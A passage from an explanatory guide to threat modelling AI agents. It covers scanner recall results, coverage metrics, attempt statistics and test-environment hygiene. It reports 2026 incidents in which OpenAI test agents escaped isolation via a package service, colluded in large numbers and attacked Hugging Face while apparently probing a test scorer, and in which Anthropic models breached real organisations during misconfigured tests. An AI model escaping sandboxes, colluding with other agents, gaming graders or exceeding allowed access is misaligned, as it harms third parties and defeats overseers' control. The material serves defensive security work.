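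The researchers planted threats in four versions of their own test system. They ran each layer alone and in combination, five times per version. The table gives average recall, the share of planted threats that the scanner detected.

| Version of the system | Planted threats | All layers | Code and configuration only | Specifications only | Probes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side has its own tool server | 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
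| Several agents on each side | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Marketplace | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Both sides share a tool server | 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

Together, the layers found 14 of the 18 planted threats, counting a threat once for each version in which it appeared. Each layer found at least one threat that the others missed. For example, only the code and configuration layer found that someone could alter the records agents use to identify one another. Only the comparison of specifications found that an agent could confuse tools on different servers, and only the probes found that an agent could call a tool before the user had consented.

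All three layers missed malicious instructions in a tool's description, collusion between agents, and the gradual weakening of an agent's instructions over a long conversation. In the version with several agents, they also missed misleading text in an agent's input, a threat the scanner found in two other versions.

Aviv and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in a model's reasoning require adversarial testing, while code analysis and configuration review are better for supply-chain, cryptographic and record-keeping flaws. Their results support combining methods but don't fit this division well. The adversarial probes missed misleading input text in all three versions that contained it, while the comparison of specifications found it in two. This may be partly because the probing layer tests only threats for which someone has written an attack procedure. A team that runs an automated tool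 should therefore check which threats it actually tried before marking any as tested.

The researchers built both the scanner and the system they tested it on, because no complete public deployment of the protocol existed. This is the main limit of the evaluation, since the scanner may do worse on software written by other people. The marketplace version also had only two threats, so one more detection would have doubled its recall. The researchers did not measure how many false alarms the scanner would raise in real use, and a team would have to investigate each one.

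### Three ways to measure coverage

A manager will want to know how much of the system the team has tested. There are at least three ways to answer:

- **Component coverage** is the share of components that at least one test has examined.
- **Goal coverage** is the share of listed harmful outcomes that a test has tried to bring about.
- **Path coverage** is the share of listed routes, from an entry point to a sensitive action or store, that a test has followed from end to end.

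The shop's register has eight components and six outcomes, and the analyst traced seven routes from the entry points. Three possible programmes would score very differently:

| Programme | Components | Goals | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code and settings of every component | 8 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| Red-team the email refund | 5 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Use staff logins to attempt each outcome directly | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 |

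In the third programme, testers with staff passwords read the ticket archive, enter a false refund, copy the weights, replace the weights and shut down the mail gateway. They also enter a batch of refunds with a deliberate typing error, to see whether anything catches an honest mistake. They have attempted all six outcomes but have not emailed the agent, so they have not learned what a customer could do.

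Full component coverage can also be misleading, because it ignores how components combine. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) describe scanning an AI assistant with their tool, which reported four medium-severity findings, each a place where data passed between components without a check. A busy team might postpone any one of them, but together they meant that data went unchecked all the way from the user to the database.

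Conversely, Sinha and colleagues note that a team can build a secure system from insecure components if it has the right controls, such as the shop's proposed check on refunds.

All three measures depend on the team's own lists. The shop's seven routes leave out customers' delivery notes, so the team could score seven out of seven without testing them. A single weak attempt also counts as much as a month of work. The team should report the effort behind each score, such as the number of attempts and the testers' skill.

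### How many attempts are enough

An attack that rarely works can still be a serious risk if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A customer could send 100 emails to the shop in an afternoon.

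A team can use the same formula to put an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. Suppose the shop's testers send 300 emails and obtain no refunds. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1 per cent. A quick approximation for n failed attempts is 3 ÷ n.

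If the true success rate were at this bound, an attacker who sent another 300 emails would still have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that an attacker has at most a 10 per cent chance, the testers need about 28 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make. For an attacker with 100 emails, that is roughly 2,850 test emails, which is practical for a computer program but not for two people in a week.

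The 300 attempts must also be independent. If testers write ten tricks in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the 300 emails count as only ten attempts. The upper bound is then about 26 per cent.

Repeating tests also matters for detection. In the scanner study, the probes found one of the planted threats in only two of five runs. At that rate, a team would miss the threat 60 per cent of the time with one run and about 22 per cent of the time with three.

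### Attackers who learn from failure

These calculations assume that the success rate stays the same, but an attacker who reads the agent's replies can improve. Suppose the first email has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next email's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 30 emails is then about 37 per cent, compared with 3 per cent without learning.

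The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents is recent evidence that AI agents can learn from one another's attempts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by trying experiments to produce information for the rest. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Agents that started later could read what earlier ones had learned, so their attempts were not independent.

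OpenAI also found that the longer its model worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its test environment and eventually join the others. A short test could therefore underestimate what the same model would do with more time.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their counts are therefore approximate. The case is also a single incident involving unusually capable models, so the shop cannot use it to estimate how quickly a dishonest customer would improve.

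Testers can allow for learning by seeing the result of each attempt before writing the next one and building on whatever nearly worked. The report should then describe the best attack they found and how long it took to find, because an average over all the attempts would hide it.

### The test environment is part of the system

A test environment has its own components, stores, permissions and trust boundaries, and an attack meant to stay inside it may get out. In 2026, agents under evaluation at two AI companies reached the systems of real organisations.

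#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring its models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. It intended to keep the agents off the internet, but let them install software through an internal package service that had internet access. Although OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, the agents reached the internet, and then systems belonging to Hugging Face and other third parties.

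In hindsight, an analyst could have found two missing boundaries. A layout by entry point would have shown the one between the test and the internet, if the analyst had treated the model's output as untrusted data and followed it outwards. That route leads through the package service to the internet, so the analyst would have asked what else protected the outside world if the service failed. OpenAI had already listed unauthorised outgoing traffic among the risks its controls addressed, but it is unclear whether the company would have planned for that particular service to fail.

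A threat model organised by component would have made the boundary between the agents easier to find. The package service is a shared data store, and Wijk and colleagues understand that its makers did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate. An analyst who listed who could write to the store and who could read from it would have put the supposedly isolated agents on both lists.

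Organising the threat model by attacker goal could have given the analyst a reason to look. "Pass the test without solving the task" is a plausible root goal once the AI system counts as a threat source. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Impossible tasks were therefore part of the risk, although they would not appear on a network diagram.

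OpenAI had programs that monitored models' reasoning in many other settings, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic as a guide to the next incident, because OpenAI made it after studying this one. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at or above a certain capability level use tools in training or testing.

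The safeguards around a model also affect what a test measures. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Results from a model tested without safeguards may therefore be a poor guide to the product, and testing the product may not show how risky it is to test the model without them.

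#### Three organisations and a misconfigured test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked for evidence that models could reach the internet from inside the tests. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a test was misconfigured and that its targets were supposed to be fictional. Three models were involved, and each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

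Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six of them, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the problem had been equally likely in every run, at a rate of about one in 23,500, a trial of 300 runs would have missed it about 99 per cent of the time. But someone checking the network settings of the affected tests might have found it in one attempt, so threats caused by wrong settings call for configuration review.

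The layout by entry point could again have exposed the missing boundary, because it leads the analyst to ask where the model's commands could end up. But an analyst working only from the design would have answered "a fictional network" and looked no further. The same mistake is possible with any layout unless someone compares the diagram with the real connections.

#### The shop's own test copy

The shop's exercises use test copies of its gateway, agent program and databases, so the analyst should include those in the diagram too. The copied mail gateway may still be able to email real customers. The copied agent program may contain the password for the live order database. The copied ticket archive holds real complaints unless someone has replaced them, and the testers may have no right to read those.

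Before each exercise, an engineer can send a message from the test gateway to an outside address that the shop controls, and confirm that it doesn't arrive. They can also try to record a refund in the live database from the test program. Both checks take minutes, and the engineer should repeat them whenever the test environment changes.

### What should reopen a threat model

A threat model describes a system on a particular date. Five kinds of change should make the team look at it again:

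| Change | Example in the shop | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier releases a new base model | Every rating that relies on how the old model behaved |
| New tool | The agent can issue gift vouchers | Routes from each entry point, and the "take money" row |
| New data source | Customers can attach photographs | Entry points, and whatever the photographs can influence |
| New permission | The fine-tuning job can edit old tickets | Who can now read or change each asset, directly or indirectly |
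| Incident | The agent pays refunds that nobody can explain | The assumption that failed, and every entry that relied on it |

Changes to the agent's instructions belong on this list too, since they can alter the model's behaviour as much as replacing the model would. The review can be short. If the shop adds a voucher tool, for example, the analyst traces the path from the customer's email to the new tool, looks for a check on vouchers and adds an entry if there isn't one.

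Shen and colleagues warn that when an agent connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a tool's operator can change the tool after the customer has audited it. The protocol does not require signatures or fixed versions that would reveal the change. A company that uses such tools should record what it approved and compare that record with what it later receives.

OpenAI notes that gaps can also arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Each one may seem too minor to prompt a review, so the team also needs to compare the whole diagram with the system on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.

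It is easy to respond to an incident by only repairing what failed. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating through the package service, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, the company blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' earlier communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

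A team that reopens its threat model after an incident looks for other routes besides the one it needs to block. In OpenAI's case, the question would have been whether isolated agents had any other way to communicate or reach the internet. The need to ask this is clearer now than it was in early July, when the evidence was split among different people.

An incident elsewhere can also be a reason for review. Anthropic found its three cases, one of them months old, only because it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. The shop could search its own records when another company reports that an agent has paid false refunds.

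### Automating the updates

Leath and Huang describe TITO, a tool that scans a program's source code for threats and classifies them using MAESTRO. A team can run it on every proposed change to the code. TITO reports only the threats that the change adds or alters, and can block the change if a threat is serious enough. A developer who adds a voucher tool would see the resulting threats before customers can use it.

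Showing only the differences addresses the complaint about volume. TITO found nine threats in the example scan of an assistant with 169 data flows, and it generated 204 recommendations for another agent of moderate complexity. Few developers would read that many every time they changed a line of code.

TITO works from source code and concentrates on the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers. In the shop, it might detect a new tool in the agent program, but it would not detect a change the supplier made to the behaviour of its base model, or a member of staff gaining access to the registry. Leath and Huang plan to add a warning when a threat model is out of date. They say that teams using the tool consistently change their habits, but they give no measurements, and Leath publishes the tool.

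Shen and colleagues automate the search for new attacks. Their platform collects reports from news feeds, research papers, vulnerability databases and web searches. A language model discards reports that seem irrelevant and assigns the rest to one or more of the 38 threats on the platform's list. A fixed table then links each threat to the matching OWASP categories, which prevents the model from inventing a link. A new kind of attack may match none of the 38 threats, so someone should read the reports that fit badly.

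The shop can't tell from a list of new attacks whether they would work on its agent. OpenAI recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to attack their systems continuously and confirm that the most important guarantees still hold. The shop could start with a simple program that sends the test agent a few refund requests that should be refused every night and checks the test order database in the morning. If a refund appears, the program can alert the agent engineer and suspend automatic refunds in the live system until someone finds the cause.
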